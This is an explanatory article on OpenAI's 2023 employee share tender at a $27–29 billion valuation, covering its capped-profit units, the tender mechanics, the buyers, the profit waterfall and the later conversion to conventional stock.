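# OpenAI's 2023 employee share tender at a $29 billion valuation

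## OpenAI's ownership in early 2023 and what its staff held

In early 2023 a group of venture capital firms bought just over $300 million of holdings in OpenAI, the San Francisco company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, from its employees. The price valued the company at $27 billion to $29 billion. The money went to the employees, not to OpenAI. They sold rights to a share of OpenAI's future profits, up to a limit, rather than ordinary stock.

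OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, so it had no shares for staff to sell. They had something to sell in 2023 because of a decision OpenAI announced in March 2019.

### OpenAI LP and the capped return

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and at the time its chief scientist, said in Stanford eCorner's *Corporate Structure for AI Companies* (2023) that OpenAI chose its structure because nonprofits have trouble raising large sums, since donors never get their money back. OpenAI needed large sums because training big neural networks takes a great deal of computing power. When it announced this structure, OpenAI (2019) expected to spend billions of dollars on cloud computing, supercomputers and "attracting and retaining talented people", and it knew of no existing legal form that would let it raise the money and still put its mission first. Its mission was to ensure that artificial general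 intelligence, roughly AI that can do most economically useful work as well as a person, benefits everyone.

OpenAI created OpenAI LP, a limited partnership that it described as a "capped-profit" company. Investors and employees became limited partners, and each agreed in advance to a cap on the total they could receive. Anything above the caps belonged to the original nonprofit. OpenAI set the cap for first-round investors at 100 times their investment, so someone who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion. It expected to offer lower multiples in later rounds, as it made progress and investors took on less risk.

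For staff, the new company mattered because it could offer what OpenAI called "startup-like equity". Young technology companies usually pay people partly in stock that may become worth a lot, which the old nonprofit could not do. OpenAI LP had around 100 employees in March 2019, and OpenAI had about 400 by the time of the sale.

The nonprofit's board kept control of the partnership. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake in it at any one time, and only directors without a stake could vote on decisions where the interests of the limited partners and the mission might conflict. OpenAI gave payouts to investors and employees as an example of such a decision. Every investor and employee also signed an agreement that OpenAI's duty to its charter came first, even if they lost their whole stake as a result.

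In April 2023, Sutskever compared the arrangement to a bond, because OpenAI's obligation ended once it had paid out what it owed, whereas an ordinary company owes its shareholders part of its profits forever. The comparison works for the maximum payout but is misleading about the minimum, because a bond obliges the borrower to pay stated amounts on stated dates, and OpenAI had made no such promise to its staff.

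### The profit participation unit

OpenAI's staff held profit participation units, or PPUs, which gave them a right to a share of the company's future profits up to a cap. Press reports often called these "shares" or "stock". The Information, a technology news site that covered the sale, more exactly called them "employee profit units".

The best evidence on the terms is a contract from the time of the sale, OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023), dated 10 April. OpenAI had set up Aestas in connection with staff units. The contract became public through a leak to the news site Vox in May 2024, covered in Business Insider's *Despite recent apologies and reassurances, documents leaked to Vox show OpenAI pressured* (2024). The contract's first page carries a warning that the company "may never make a profit" and has no obligation to try. OpenAI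 could reinvest all of its cash in research without owing the holders anything.

Under the standard terms, units vested (became the employee's to keep) over four years, with a quarter vesting on the first anniversary of the grant and the rest in equal monthly portions. The holder needed the company's consent to transfer even a vested unit. Anyone who acquired units without OpenAI admitting them as a member of Aestas was an "assignee", as was a member who had withdrawn. Assignees received their share of any profits but had no vote, no say in management and no right to see the accounts. Once a year, at their own expense, they could have an independent accounting firm check that the company had paid them what it owed. The company could buy them out at fair market value whenever it chose.

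| | Ordinary share | Stock option | OpenAI's PPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the holder owns | A fraction of the company | A right to buy shares later at a fixed price | A right to part of future profits |
| What the employee pays | Often nothing, when the share is part of their pay | The fixed price, on buying the shares | Nothing |
| Vote | Usually yes | Not before buying the shares | None for assignees |
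| When it brings in money | On a dividend, a sale or a takeover | On selling shares that are worth more than the fixed price | On a payout of profits, or in a sale that OpenAI approves |
| Upper limit | None | None | The profit cap |

The row on when the holding brings in money matters most for the 2023 sale. A share in a loss-making company can still be valuable, since someone may buy the company or it may list on a stock exchange. Raines, in *OpenAI isn't selling equity* (Sherwood News, 2024), gives the example of Uber, which went public without ever having made a profit. But a PPU in a company that never makes a profit is worth nothing unless the holder sells it to someone who expects one, and OpenAI was far from profitable. Mathews and Kahn (2023), in *Microsoft is weighing $10 billion investment in OpenAI, sources say*, reported for Fortune that it had taken in about $35 million in 2022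 and was making heavy losses, though it projected revenue of $1 billion by 2024. Employees who wanted cash in the next few years could realistically get it only by selling to an investor.

OpenAI also used the latest price investors had paid staff for their units to tell job candidates what their own units were worth, according to the pay-data site Levels.fyi, which Raines quotes. For tax purposes, however, former employees said in CNBC's *OpenAI ex-employees worry about company’s control over their millions of dollars* (2024) that with every grant they had to send the US tax authority a form giving its fair market value as $0. The two figures can both be defensible, since a right to future profits may have no value on the day of the grant if there is nothing yet to distribute, while an investor will still pay for the chance of a distribution later. The value OpenAI quoted to recruits therefore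 depended on investors' willingness to buy.

The size of the cap on staff units in 2023 is much less clear. Sutskever said only that people who joined earlier had higher caps. *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, a detailed forum post on the subject, says, "how employee equity works is not clear to me." Pay-data sites later circulated a cap of ten times, but that figure appears neither in OpenAI's 2019 announcement nor in Raines's article, and it may not have applied to the units on sale in 2023.

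The same caution applies to the rule that staff must hold their units for two years before selling. Fortune (2024) reported a condition of this kind for a sale to the Japanese investor SoftBank in December 2024, and described the holdings as restricted stock units, another form of staff stock. Descriptions from after October 2025 concern a different corporate structure, because OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation with conventional stock that month (OpenAI, *Our structure*).

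### How a tender offer works

The 2023 sale was a tender offer, in which named buyers make a limited-time offer to buy existing holdings at a fixed price. Each holder receives the offer individually and decides whether to accept it, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) explains in *Tender Offer*, a page on its site for investors.

A private company's management plays a large part in a tender offer. Carta's *A founder's guide to the tender offer* explains the procedure clearly, though its enthusiasm for these sales should be discounted because Carta sells software for running them. An investor, or a group with a lead investor, offers to buy a set number of shares at a set price. The company confirms the price and total, gets its board's approval, and has lawyers prepare the documents, which normally include financial statements and a list of risks. It also decides who may sell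 and how much. Holders then have at least 20 business days to review the documents and decide whether to sell. If they offer more shares than the buyers want, each seller's amount is usually reduced proportionally. When the offer closes, the buyers' cash goes to the sellers.

Regulation 14E, the SEC's basic set of rules for tender offers, also covers private companies, according to *Structuring an Employee Tender Offer Program*, a guide by the law firm Carlton Fields. A newer SEC order cuts the minimum offer period to ten business days for some private companies, but only when the buyer is the company or its wholly owned subsidiary, as Law360's *7 Key Questions About SEC's Faster Tender Offer Path* explains. The order therefore doesn't cover sales like OpenAI's in 2023, in which the buyers were outsiders.

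The Aestas contract gave OpenAI control over these sales. Only fully vested units could qualify. The manager of Aestas, OpenAI GP LLC, decided how many units people could sell, when and at what price, as well as which holders could take part and which investors could buy. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, signed on behalf of OpenAI GP LLC, through which the nonprofit also controlled the business. Buyers acquired "corresponding units" in a separate management company rather than acquiring the employees' Aestas units directly.

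OpenAI wrote in an internal document, which CNBC obtained, that the law required it to share certain information with all buyers and sellers in the same tender offer. It said that in earlier offers this had included detailed financial data and unpublished information about its deals with Microsoft, sometimes while the two companies were still negotiating.

All of this is a secondary sale, in which existing holdings change hands. In a primary investment, the company issues new holdings and keeps the money. Suppose investors value a company at $27 billion and spend $300 million. In a secondary sale, they get about 1.1 percent of the company, the sellers receive the $300 million, and the company's finances don't change. In a primary investment, they also get about 1.1 percent, but the company receives the $300 million, everyone else's percentage shrinks slightly, and the post-money valuation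 (the value including the new money) is $27.3 billion. A reported valuation can come from either kind of transaction.

### The earlier sale in 2021

Staff had sold units before. According to an internal OpenAI document reported by CNBC, the first tender offer was in mid-2021 and the second was between April and June 2023. Accounts disagree on the earlier price. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI, the startup behind ChatGPT, discusses tender offer* (2023), which drew on a Wall Street Journal report, gives a valuation of $14 billion for the 2021 offer. Bloomberg's *ChatGPT Creator OpenAI in Talks for $29 Billion Value, WSJ Says* (2023), which summarised the same report, describes the new price as almost double the old one, implying about the same figure.

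The Information had reported a higher valuation a few months earlier. Several people with knowledge of the deal told the publication that existing shareholders had sold shares to investors including Sequoia Capital, Tiger Global Management, Bedrock Capital and Andreessen Horowitz at a price that valued OpenAI at nearly $20 billion. The report placed the sale "last year", which means 2021, since the report came out in October 2022, as SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI reportedly in advanced talks to raise funding from Microsoft* (2022) shows. Mathews and Kahn repeated the phrase "last year" in January 2023, so a reader of their piece would naturally take the year to be 2022.

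It is uncertain whether these were one sale or two. OpenAI's document lists a single tender offer before 2023, which suggests one sale and a disagreement among sources about the valuation. But The Information wrote of "existing shareholders", not staff, and a private deal arranged by early investors would not appear in a list of tender offers. The rise to $29 billion in 2023 was a doubling in about two years if the earlier valuation was $14 billion, but 45 percent if it was $20 billion.

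### Microsoft's investment in January 2023

While OpenAI was arranging the staff sale, it was negotiating a far larger primary investment. On 10 January 2023, Mathews and Kahn reported that Microsoft planned to invest up to $10 billion, separately from the venture capitalists' offer to staff. The companies announced the investment on 23 January. OpenAI (2023) called it a "multi-year, multi-billion dollar investment" without giving a total, and said the company remained a capped-profit company controlled by the nonprofit.

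The $10 billion figure for Microsoft's 2023 investment comes from unnamed sources. One told Bloomberg that the total was $10 billion over several years, according to *It's raining money for ChatGPT company OpenAI* (Bass, 2023). Two others said that much of the value would come as computing power on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Microsoft had already invested $1 billion in 2019 and more in 2021. CNBC later put its total backing at roughly $13 billion, which implies that about $3 billion of commitments came before the 2023 deal.

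Microsoft committed $10 billion, more than thirty times the size of the staff sale. OpenAI planned to spend the new capital on computing, research and staff costs, according to Fortune's sources. Microsoft also obtained a priority claim on the OpenAI profits that the staff units depended on.

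## How the sale was made: price, sellers, buyers and dates

The Information reported that OpenAI began arranging the sale in autumn 2022, alongside its talks with Microsoft. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November, while both sets of talks were under way. Kahn (2023) noted in *The inside story of ChatGPT* that a cynic might connect the release with the fundraising, and that OpenAI called the timing a coincidence. His account mostly supports OpenAI, since the company had set the chatbot aside for a while after a lukewarm response from testers, and its president, Greg Brockman, wasn't sure it would work when OpenAI put it online.

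According to Semafor's *Microsoft eyes $10 billion bet on ChatGPT* (2023), documents that prospective investors received around December gave the end of 2022 as the target for closing Microsoft's deal, in which venture firms would also take part. Microsoft and OpenAI did not announce their agreement until 23 January, and the staff sale took until April.

The sale became public on 5 January 2023. The Wall Street Journal's *ChatGPT Creator in Investor Talks at $29 Billion Valuation* reported that two venture capital firms, Thrive Capital and Founders Fund, were in talks to buy at least $300 million of holdings from existing owners such as employees, at a price that valued OpenAI at around $29 billion. Five days later, Mathews and Kahn wrote that Fortune had independently confirmed the valuation, but that the terms could still change. Kahn's sources said that by 25 January the offer was "heavily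 oversubscribed", meaning investors wanted to buy more than was for sale.

On 17 April The Information reported, citing one person with direct knowledge, that OpenAI had told employees the offer was final. Two people put the valuation at roughly $27 billion, but The Information could not learn the size of the deal. On 28 April the technology site TechCrunch reported that OpenAI had closed a sale of more than $300 million at a valuation of $27 billion to $29 billion, and named the buyers.

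OpenAI's internal document put the offer between April and June, which fits these dates only if "final" is read loosely. Tender offers usually stay open for at least 20 business days, so one that had closed by 17 April must have opened in March. Either OpenAI dated the offer by its closing, or the terms were final in mid-April and some of the selling happened later. The Aestas contract governing staff units is dated 10 April, a week before The Information's report, so OpenAI may have revised it for the sale.

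### The sellers and their proceeds

Employees may not have been the only sellers. In January, Mathews and Kahn wrote of "employees and other insiders", and Kahn later listed executives, employees and founders. Semafor's summary of the Journal's report included early investors. The Information's April article mentioned only staff. The share of the $300 million that went to people other than ordinary employees is not public.

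If the $300 million had been split evenly among the roughly 400 people who worked at OpenAI in April, each would have received $750,000. Nobody outside the deal knows how many people sold or what each received, but the average among sellers was probably higher, since staff in their first year would normally have had no vested units to sell. Kahn put the staff at around 300 in January, which would make an even split $1 million each.

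The buyers paid the sellers more than three times what OpenAI had expected to spend on its whole staff in 2022. The company had projected staff costs of $89.31 million for that year, not counting stock options, according to documents that Fortune obtained.

### The buyers

Reports based on TechCrunch's article differ on who bought the shares. The technology site HackerNoon listed Founders Fund, Sequoia Capital, Andreessen Horowitz, Thrive and K2 Global. The Indian news outlet Bharat Express left out Founders Fund and included Tiger Global, an investment firm that had bought OpenAI holdings in the earlier sale. TechCrunch may have changed its list after publication, or one of the sites may have miscopied it. Neither site mentions a correction, and no public correction notice settles the question, so Tiger Global's part in the 2023 sale is unconfirmed.

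The venture firms Sequoia and Andreessen Horowitz were adding to stakes they had bought in the earlier sale. Founders Fund is the firm of Peter Thiel, who was among OpenAI's first donors in 2015. It is missing from one list of buyers in April, but the Journal had named it as a likely buyer in January, so there is less reason to doubt that it took part. K2 Global appears on both lists. No amount has been publicly reported for any of these four firms.

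Thrive, a New York firm founded by Joshua Kushner, is the only buyer with a reported investment amount. It invested nearly $130 million at a $29 billion valuation in early 2023, according to the Fortune profile *The rise of Joshua Kushner* (Shontell, 2023). If all of that went into the staff sale, Thrive bought more than 40 percent of the shares sold and the other firms bought the remaining $170 million or so.

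Thrive may not have spent all of the $130 million on employees' shares, however. Shontell wrote that Thrive "led a round", and used the term "tender offer" only for a later purchase. A 2024 Financial Times profile, reproduced in Today in the Markets' *Thrive Capital*, counted the $130 million separately from an undisclosed amount of stock that Thrive had bought from employees. If so, some or all of the $130 million could have bought new shares from OpenAI itself. The Journal and the reports of TechCrunch's article both say Thrive took part in the staff sale, so it probably did buy from staff, but the amount is uncertain.

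The date of Thrive's investment is also disputed. Stern (2025) wrote in *The New World*, a profile of Kushner, that Thrive submitted a term sheet (an outline of proposed terms) for $130 million at a $29 billion valuation in spring 2022, and that OpenAI received no other. Elsewhere, the profile gives the amount as $150 million. The Next Web's *Thrive Capital's first investor letter* also dates the firm's first backing to 2022. An agreement in 2022 that closed in early 2023 would reconcile the accounts, but spring looks too early. Stern put OpenAI's revenue at the time at $50 million, which is the annual rate Shontell gave for early 2023. Stern also wrote that Thrive previewed GPT-3, which OpenAI had already built before it began work on ChatGPT in early 2022.

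The claim that nobody else submitted a term sheet is hard to reconcile with an oversubscribed offer in January 2023, unless they refer to different times. One firm may have been alone in wanting to invest at that price before ChatGPT's release, but two months after it, investors were competing to invest.

### Three readings of the valuation

Most of the confusion over the price comes from mixing up the staff sale with Microsoft's investment. The Journal reported $29 billion as the valuation for the staff sale and did not mention new money. Semafor later reported that the figure was a post-money valuation that included new investment, $10 billion of it from Microsoft.

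If the $29 billion included $10 billion of new money, existing holdings were worth about $19 billion. That would be 36 percent more than the Journal's 2021 figure of $14 billion, rather than double it, and slightly less than The Information's figure of nearly $20 billion. This assumes that Microsoft bought new holdings of the same kind as everyone else's, which is doubtful because it had a special claim on profits. Mathews and Kahn described the two deals as separate, and the Journal compared the $29 billion with the price in the 2021 tender offer. The Journal's reading is therefore more likely for the staff sale, though Semafor's has never been ruled out.

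For the staff sale, the $27 billion valuation is better supported than $29 billion, because it came from people with direct knowledge of the discussions when the sale was being completed. The price may have fallen between January, when it was still being negotiated, and April. Or Thrive may have made a separate investment at $29 billion while staff sold at $27 billion, which would account for the range in TechCrunch's report. Microsoft's investment does not explain the $2 billion difference, because Microsoft put in far more than that and the staff sale brought in no new money.

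The third confusion was an outright error. In *OpenAI closes $300 million funding round at $27 billion-$29 billion valuation*, Babu summarised TechCrunch's article for Reuters. Reuters first put the sale at $10 billion or $10.3 billion, then corrected the figure to $300 million in the headline and text. The $10.3 billion figure looks like Microsoft's $10 billion plus the $300 million staff sale. Even the corrected headline calls the sale a "funding round". Other outlets made a milder form of the same mistake. HackerNoon wrote that OpenAI had "raised" the money, and Breakingviews' *Capital Calls* (2023) wrote that it had "secured" it.

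### The price against OpenAI's finances

Documents that Fortune obtained projected OpenAI's 2022 revenue at just under $30 million, which was tiny for a company at this price and a little below the $35 million that Mathews and Kahn had reported. They forecast $200 million for 2023 and more than $1 billion for 2024. Reuters had published both forecasts in December 2022, as Bloomberg noted, so investors could have known them before the sale became public.

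| Year | Revenue | $27 billion as a multiple of revenue | $29 billion as a multiple of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 (projected) | $30 million | 900 | 967 |
| 2023 (forecast) | $200 million | 135 | 145 |
| 2024 (forecast) | $1 billion | 27 | 29 |

Buyers were thus paying almost entirely for future growth. HackerNoon pointed out that OpenAI's $29 billion valuation was higher than eBay's, at about $24.6 billion, and roughly twice that of Snap, the company behind Snapchat. eBay and Snap were listed companies, so investors could sell their shares on any trading day.

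OpenAI's 2022 costs were much larger than its revenue. It projected $416.45 million for computing and data, $89.31 million for staff and $38.75 million for other operating expenses. Computing and data made up about three quarters of the $544.5 million total.

Kahn also gives $544.5 million as the projected net loss, which can't be right if the three items are all of OpenAI's costs, because net loss is costs minus revenue. With revenue of $30 million, the loss would be about $515 million. Another Fortune article gives about $508 million, which would fit revenue of about $36 million. The AI news site The Decoder later reported a loss of around $540 million, which could mean that OpenAI had costs beyond the three listed or that the year turned out worse than projected. On any of these figures, OpenAI spent at least $15 for every dollar of revenue.

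Altman said publicly that each ChatGPT conversation cost "single-digit cents" in computing, which Kahn estimated came to many millions of dollars a month. The documents included a revenue forecast but no projection of how expenses would grow or when OpenAI might make a profit. This was the most important omission for buyers, because they were purchasing a right to future profits.

### Arguments over the price

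The case for valuing OpenAI at $27 billion or more rested mainly on how fast people had taken up ChatGPT. More than a million people used it within five days of its launch, while Facebook took ten months to reach that number. The Decoder argued that this growth could justify the valuation, citing an estimate of well over 100 million users since the launch, but added that nobody knew how regularly they came back. ChatGPT was also free at first, so its popularity was weak evidence of what users would pay.

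Kushner's reasoning is the best documented of any buyer's. On a walk in March 2022, Altman had told him that OpenAI was not a safe bet because Microsoft held a large and complicated stake, and competitors might copy any technical lead and wipe out the profits. According to Shontell, Kushner thought OpenAI was the best AI company with the best team, and that backing the best would pay off in time even at a steep price. In Stern's account, he told colleagues to look past the nonprofit structure and Microsoft's position because a company that created enough value could solve its other problems. Both profiles drew on interviews with Kushner and appeared after the investment had gained value on paper, so they may make his reasoning sound more certain than it was.

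Breakingviews argued that the buyers themselves improved OpenAI's chances, because raising scarce funding from the biggest names in technology would make it harder for competitors to break through. Funding was scarce, and Mathews and Kahn (2023) described founders struggling to get investors even to pick up the phone. But none of the $300 million reached OpenAI, so the sale could hurt competitors only indirectly, by tying up money that might have gone to them or persuading others that OpenAI would win.

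Some investors told The Wall Street Journal that they weren't convinced the technology could bring in significant revenue. Semafor observed that OpenAI hadn't yet worked out a business model. The publication expected fierce competition from companies such as Stability AI, which made image generators, and said it was unclear what would stop customers from moving to a rival. Kahn compared ChatGPT to Netscape Navigator, the browser that brought the web to a mass public in 1994 and soon lost its lead. Altman was also cautious in public, telling investors in January that systems like ChatGPT were "impressive but not robust".

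The doubts about revenue turned out to be wrong. By autumn 2023 OpenAI's revenue was running at roughly $1.3 billion a year, according to Shontell, already above its forecast for 2024. The doubts about profit were harder to dismiss, since higher revenue helps the holder of a profit right only if money is left after costs. Shontell also warns that buyers in tender offers may have low priority for payment if the company collapses. At OpenAI, buyers had to consider payment priority even if the company succeeded, because Microsoft had a priority claim on the profits.

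## What the buyers received under the profit caps

Buyers in the 2023 sale could make money by collecting a share of OpenAI's profits or reselling their holdings at a higher price. Their share of profits depended on the profit waterfall, the order in which OpenAI would pay each group of holders. In January 2023, Fortune obtained documents describing the waterfall.

### The order of payment

| Stage | Who receives the profits | When the stage ends |
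|---|---|---|
| 1 | OpenAI's first investors ("first close partners") | They have recovered their principal |
| 2 | Microsoft 75 percent, staff and other investors 25 percent | Microsoft has recovered $13 billion |
| 3 | Microsoft 49 percent, staff and other investors 49 percent, the nonprofit 2 percent | Microsoft has reached $92 billion and the others about $150 billion |
| 4 | The nonprofit 100 percent | Never |

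Microsoft's $13 billion included an earlier $2 billion investment that, Kahn noted, nobody had disclosed until Fortune reported it that month. Semafor gave the same percentages for Microsoft but could not establish whether OpenAI's spending on Microsoft's cloud service would count towards the $13 billion. If it did, Microsoft would recover its money sooner, and the share of profits going to staff and other investors would then rise from 25 to 49 percent.

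Microsoft's cap is the best-documented part of the waterfall because Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder, sued both companies. In May 2026 the court saw a January 2023 memo to Microsoft's board, which gave a "target redemption amount" of $92 billion on the $13 billion investment, according to California Insider. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, confirmed the figures on the witness stand but said the return could just as easily have been zero, GeekWire reported. Kahn called the $92 billion a profit, which could mean it excludes the original $13 billion, but the memo's wording reads more like a total. The $150 billion figure for everyone else still comes from Fortune's documents.

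Mathews and Kahn's first article on the documents seems to assign the whole $150 billion to the venture firms buying from staff, which would be 500 times their $300 million. Kahn's fuller account two weeks later assigns it to venture investors and employees together. The later version is far more plausible, because OpenAI had no obvious reason to offer the 2023 buyers five times the multiple it gave its first investors.

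### An illustration of the possible return

The payout on an individual unit is not public, so the figures below are only an illustration. They leave out stage 1 and are based on the assumptions that all staff and other investors are treated equally, that this group keeps receiving 49 percent until it reaches its cap, and that OpenAI pays out all its profits.

The portion of the group's claims that $300 million bought depends on what the $29 billion valuation covered. If it covered every claim on OpenAI's profits, the group's 49 percent was worth $14.2 billion, and the buyers received about 2.1 percent of the group's claims. If it covered only the group's own units, excluding Microsoft's and the nonprofit's claims, the group's claims were worth the full $29 billion, and the buyers received about 1 percent of them.

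| | Group's claims worth $14.2 billion | Group's claims worth $29 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Part of the group's claims bought for $300 million | 2.1 percent | 1.0 percent |
| Total OpenAI profit needed to recover the purchase price | $37.5 billion | $68 billion |
| Most the buyers could receive | $3.2 billion | $1.6 billion |
| Maximum as a multiple of the price | 10.6 | 5.2 |

In the first case, the buyers would get their money back once the whole group had received $14.2 billion. By the time Microsoft had collected its $13 billion, OpenAI would have made $17.3 billion in profit and the group would have received $4.3 billion of it. The group would then receive 49 percent of further profit, so the remaining $9.9 billion would take another $20.2 billion of profit, or $37.5 billion in all.

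In either case, the group would reach its cap only after OpenAI had made about $315 billion in profit. According to Kahn, Microsoft had earned $85 billion before tax in the previous twelve months. If OpenAI earned profits at that rate, the buyers would break even in five to ten months and receive the maximum payout after nearly four years. If the staff sale took place at a $27 billion valuation, the maximum multiples rise slightly, to 11.3 and 5.6.

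A return of 10.6 times the purchase price is excellent if it takes ten years, at about 27 percent a year, but over twenty years it is about 12 percent a year. The lower maximum of 5.2 times equals 18 percent a year over ten years and less than 9 percent over twenty. Semafor noted that venture investors hope for 20 or 30 times their money from a deal. They need a few such returns to cover their losses on the many startups that fail. On these assumptions, OpenAI's profits could never have provided a return that large.

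### Uncertainty about the buyers' own cap

The assumption of equal treatment is probably wrong, because Semafor reported that the cap differed between sets of investors. Altman said in 2021 that the multiple was in "single digits", apparently for new investments. If OpenAI applied a similar limit to the 2023 buyers, the 10.6 in the illustration is too high.

It is also unclear whether buyers took on the sellers' caps or OpenAI set new ones. If each unit kept a fixed dollar cap, an early employee's unit would have been worth more than a recent hire's, because people who joined earlier had higher caps. That fits poorly with an offer that paid every seller the same price. A new cap, set as a multiple of what the buyer paid, would fit better. The buyers acquired "corresponding units" in a separate company, so OpenAI could have done either.

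OpenAI may also have agreed to loosen the caps over time. According to California Insider, Microsoft's $92 billion target was to rise with inflation and by an additional 20 percent a year from 2025 until Microsoft had received it. At 20 percent a year, a cap doubles in less than four years. The Economist reported in 2023 that the cap on investors' profits would grow at this rate, without limiting the change to Microsoft. The rule may have covered all investors, or The Economist may have described Microsoft's terms too broadly. If the rule covered the 2023 buyers, a single increase in 2025 would have raised their maximum to 12.7 or 6.2 times the price.

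### Control and the risk of receiving nothing

The buyers got a share in the profit waterfall but no say in how OpenAI was run. In November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman without warning the investors, and he returned only after a staff revolt. Mathews (2023), in *How OpenAI's unusual governance structure backfired*, explained that venture firms that had bought through tender offers had no board seats and little leverage. The investment materials she reviewed also did not seem to contain a "key man" clause, a common term that protects investors if a particular executive leaves. Sequoia and Tiger Global negotiated behind the scenes for Altman's return but had no formal power to bring it about.

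OpenAI also told investors on its website that it would be wise to view an investment "in the spirit of a donation", and that it was hard to know what role money would play once artificial general intelligence (AGI) existed. heise online's *Investments are donations* pointed out that OpenAI gave this warning while looking for ways to become a more conventional profit-making company. The warning matched the terms of the units, under which OpenAI had no duty to pay anything out, so it was more than the kind of risk statement companies often publish to protect themselves from lawsuits.

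Hays (2024), in *OpenAI's $100 billion mega deal doesn't make a lot of sense*, also raised the possibility that investors might receive no return from AGI because it fell outside OpenAI's existing licensing arrangements. This seems overstated. A licence determines who may use a system, and OpenAI's holders would still have had a claim on any profits the company distributed. But Hays was right that what investors would get from OpenAI's success was still "opaque" in August 2024.

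### Resale at a higher price

Buyers could make money without waiting for profits by selling their holdings to another investor at a higher price, but OpenAI had to approve the sale. In a notice about unauthorised sales of its equity, OpenAI warned that it would not recognise a sale that got around its transfer restrictions, and that the purchase would then carry "no economic value". Buyers could also keep their holdings in the hope that the company would list on a stock exchange.

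OpenAI's valuation rose enormously after the sale:

| Date | Occasion | Valuation | Multiple of $29 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around the end of 2023 | Later staff sale | $86 billion | 3.0 |
| October 2024 | $6.6 billion investment round | $157 billion | 5.4 |
| Early 2025 | $40 billion investment round | $300 billion | 10.3 |
| October 2025 | Recapitalization | $500 billion | 17.2 |
| March 2026 | $122 billion investment round | $852 billion | 29.4 |
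| November 2026 | First $11 billion of a new round | $1.25 trillion | 43.1 |

The 2024 figure comes from Axios' *OpenAI raises $6.6 billion in largest VC round ever* (2024) and the early 2025 one from PC Gamer. The $500 billion figure follows from OpenAI's statement that a 26 percent stake was worth about $130 billion. The $852 billion figure comes from CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*. The latest figure, reported in Deutscher's *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (2026), comes from unnamed sources who spoke to Bloomberg.

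These multiples overstate the buyers' gain, partly because each later investment round diluted their percentage stake. The caps were a bigger limit on that gain. No investor should pay more for a capped right than its maximum payout, so the 2023 buyers could not avoid the cap by reselling unless the next investor expected it to be removed.

In this illustration, the cap would soon have limited investors' returns. If staff and other investors held 49 percent of the claims, those claims would have been worth $147 billion at the $300 billion valuation of early 2025, just under their $150 billion cap. An investor paying that price could have gained almost nothing, and would have had to wait for OpenAI to make about $315 billion. If the group's claims had accounted for the whole valuation, their price would have passed the cap in October 2024. Later investors negotiated their own terms, so the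 group's actual limit may have been higher by then. Even so, these prices make sense mainly if investors believed that OpenAI would remove the caps, and by late 2024 they were making removal a condition of investing.

### How the caps ended

OpenAI explained that it needed more money than it could raise under the old structure. In December 2024 it wrote that investors at this scale "need conventional equity and less structural bespokeness" (Fortune, 2024). In May 2025 Altman also argued that a capped-profit structure had made sense when it looked as though one AGI project might dominate, but not with many strong AGI companies.

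Investors in the October 2024 round could ask for their money back if OpenAI did not complete its restructuring within two years, according to Axios. Thrive, which led that round, had no power to change OpenAI's structure when it bought staff units in 2023, but it could set conditions when it supplied new money. Thrive also stood to gain on its older units. SoftBank had leverage too, because part of its investment depended on the restructuring. *OpenAI Reorganizes For Profit* put that part at half of $40 billion, while eWeek's *OpenAI Restructures Into For-Profit Company, Retains Nonprofit Control* reported that SoftBank could have cut a $30 billion contribution to $20 billion.

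Microsoft also had to agree to any change to its profit rights. Those rights lowered the value of newer investors' holdings, and The Information reported during the 2024 fundraising that Microsoft executives did not want to give them up.

OpenAI completed the recapitalization on 28 October 2025. Its business became OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation, meaning a for-profit company that must also pursue a stated public mission. The Information had reported in May that OpenAI would exchange its profit-sharing units for more traditional stock and remove the caps. OpenAI says all holders now own the same type of stock and share proportionally in any rise in its value. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received 26 percent, Microsoft roughly 27 percent, and current and former employees and other investors the remaining 47 percent.

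OpenAI has not published the rate at which it exchanged the units from the 2023 sale for stock, but its other figures allow a rough estimate. The 47 percent held by staff and investors was worth $235 billion, but part of it belonged to people who had invested since 2023. According to OpenAI, recent funding rounds had reduced Microsoft's stake from 32.5 percent to about 27 percent. If those rounds diluted all earlier holders equally, the new investors owned about 17 percent of the company. That leaves about 30 percent, or $150 billion, for staff and earlier investors, which happens to equal the group's old cap.

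On the same assumptions, the 2023 buyers' part of this was worth $3.2 billion or $1.6 billion, again 10.6 or 5.2 times what they had paid. The actual figure was probably lower, because OpenAI had hired many people since 2023 and given them units too. The recapitalization therefore gave the buyers stock initially worth about as much as their old maximum, which under the waterfall they would have received only after hundreds of billions of dollars in profits.

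The buyers' gains passed the old maximum in 2026. If the $852 billion valuation in March included the $122 billion of new money, existing shares had risen 46 percent since the recapitalization. The November price was roughly another 44 percent higher. The 2023 buyers would then have had about 22 or 11 times their money, around double the most the caps would have allowed. Both multiples are well below the 43 times in the table, mainly because of dilution and the much larger stake the nonprofit received in the recapitalization.

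These are still paper gains for any buyer who has not sold. OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock market listing in June 2026 and, according to Deutscher, plans to go public in 2027. OpenAI announced that Sequoia, Andreessen Horowitz and Thrive all invested more in the March round, so at least these three were not simply trying to get out. They still have little control, because the Foundation appoints every member of the company's board. The Foundation also holds a warrant that will give it more shares, diluting other holders, if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

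### What the nonprofit gave up

Critics of the restructuring objected that these gains came at the public's expense. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* argued that OpenAI had a legally enforceable duty to put the public's interests before those of investors and to carefully restrict investors' claims on it. The economist Luigi Zingales doubted that the change was necessary, since a cap of 100 times the investment did not really limit OpenAI's ability to raise funds. His argument works better for the investors of 2019 than for later ones, whose caps were probably much lower. The conditions attached to the 2024 and 2025 funding rounds also suggest that the caps had become an obstacle.

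Under the 2023 profit-sharing terms, Microsoft, staff and other investors could together receive about $242 billion, and nearly everything else would go to the nonprofit. The nonprofit's 26 percent stake is worth more than its share under those terms if OpenAI's total profits stay below about $327 billion, and less if they go higher. At $1 trillion of profit, the nonprofit would have received $758 billion under the caps, compared with $260 billion from its stake. Counting later investors' claims, the planned increases in Microsoft's cap and the nonprofit's warrant would raise the break-even point.

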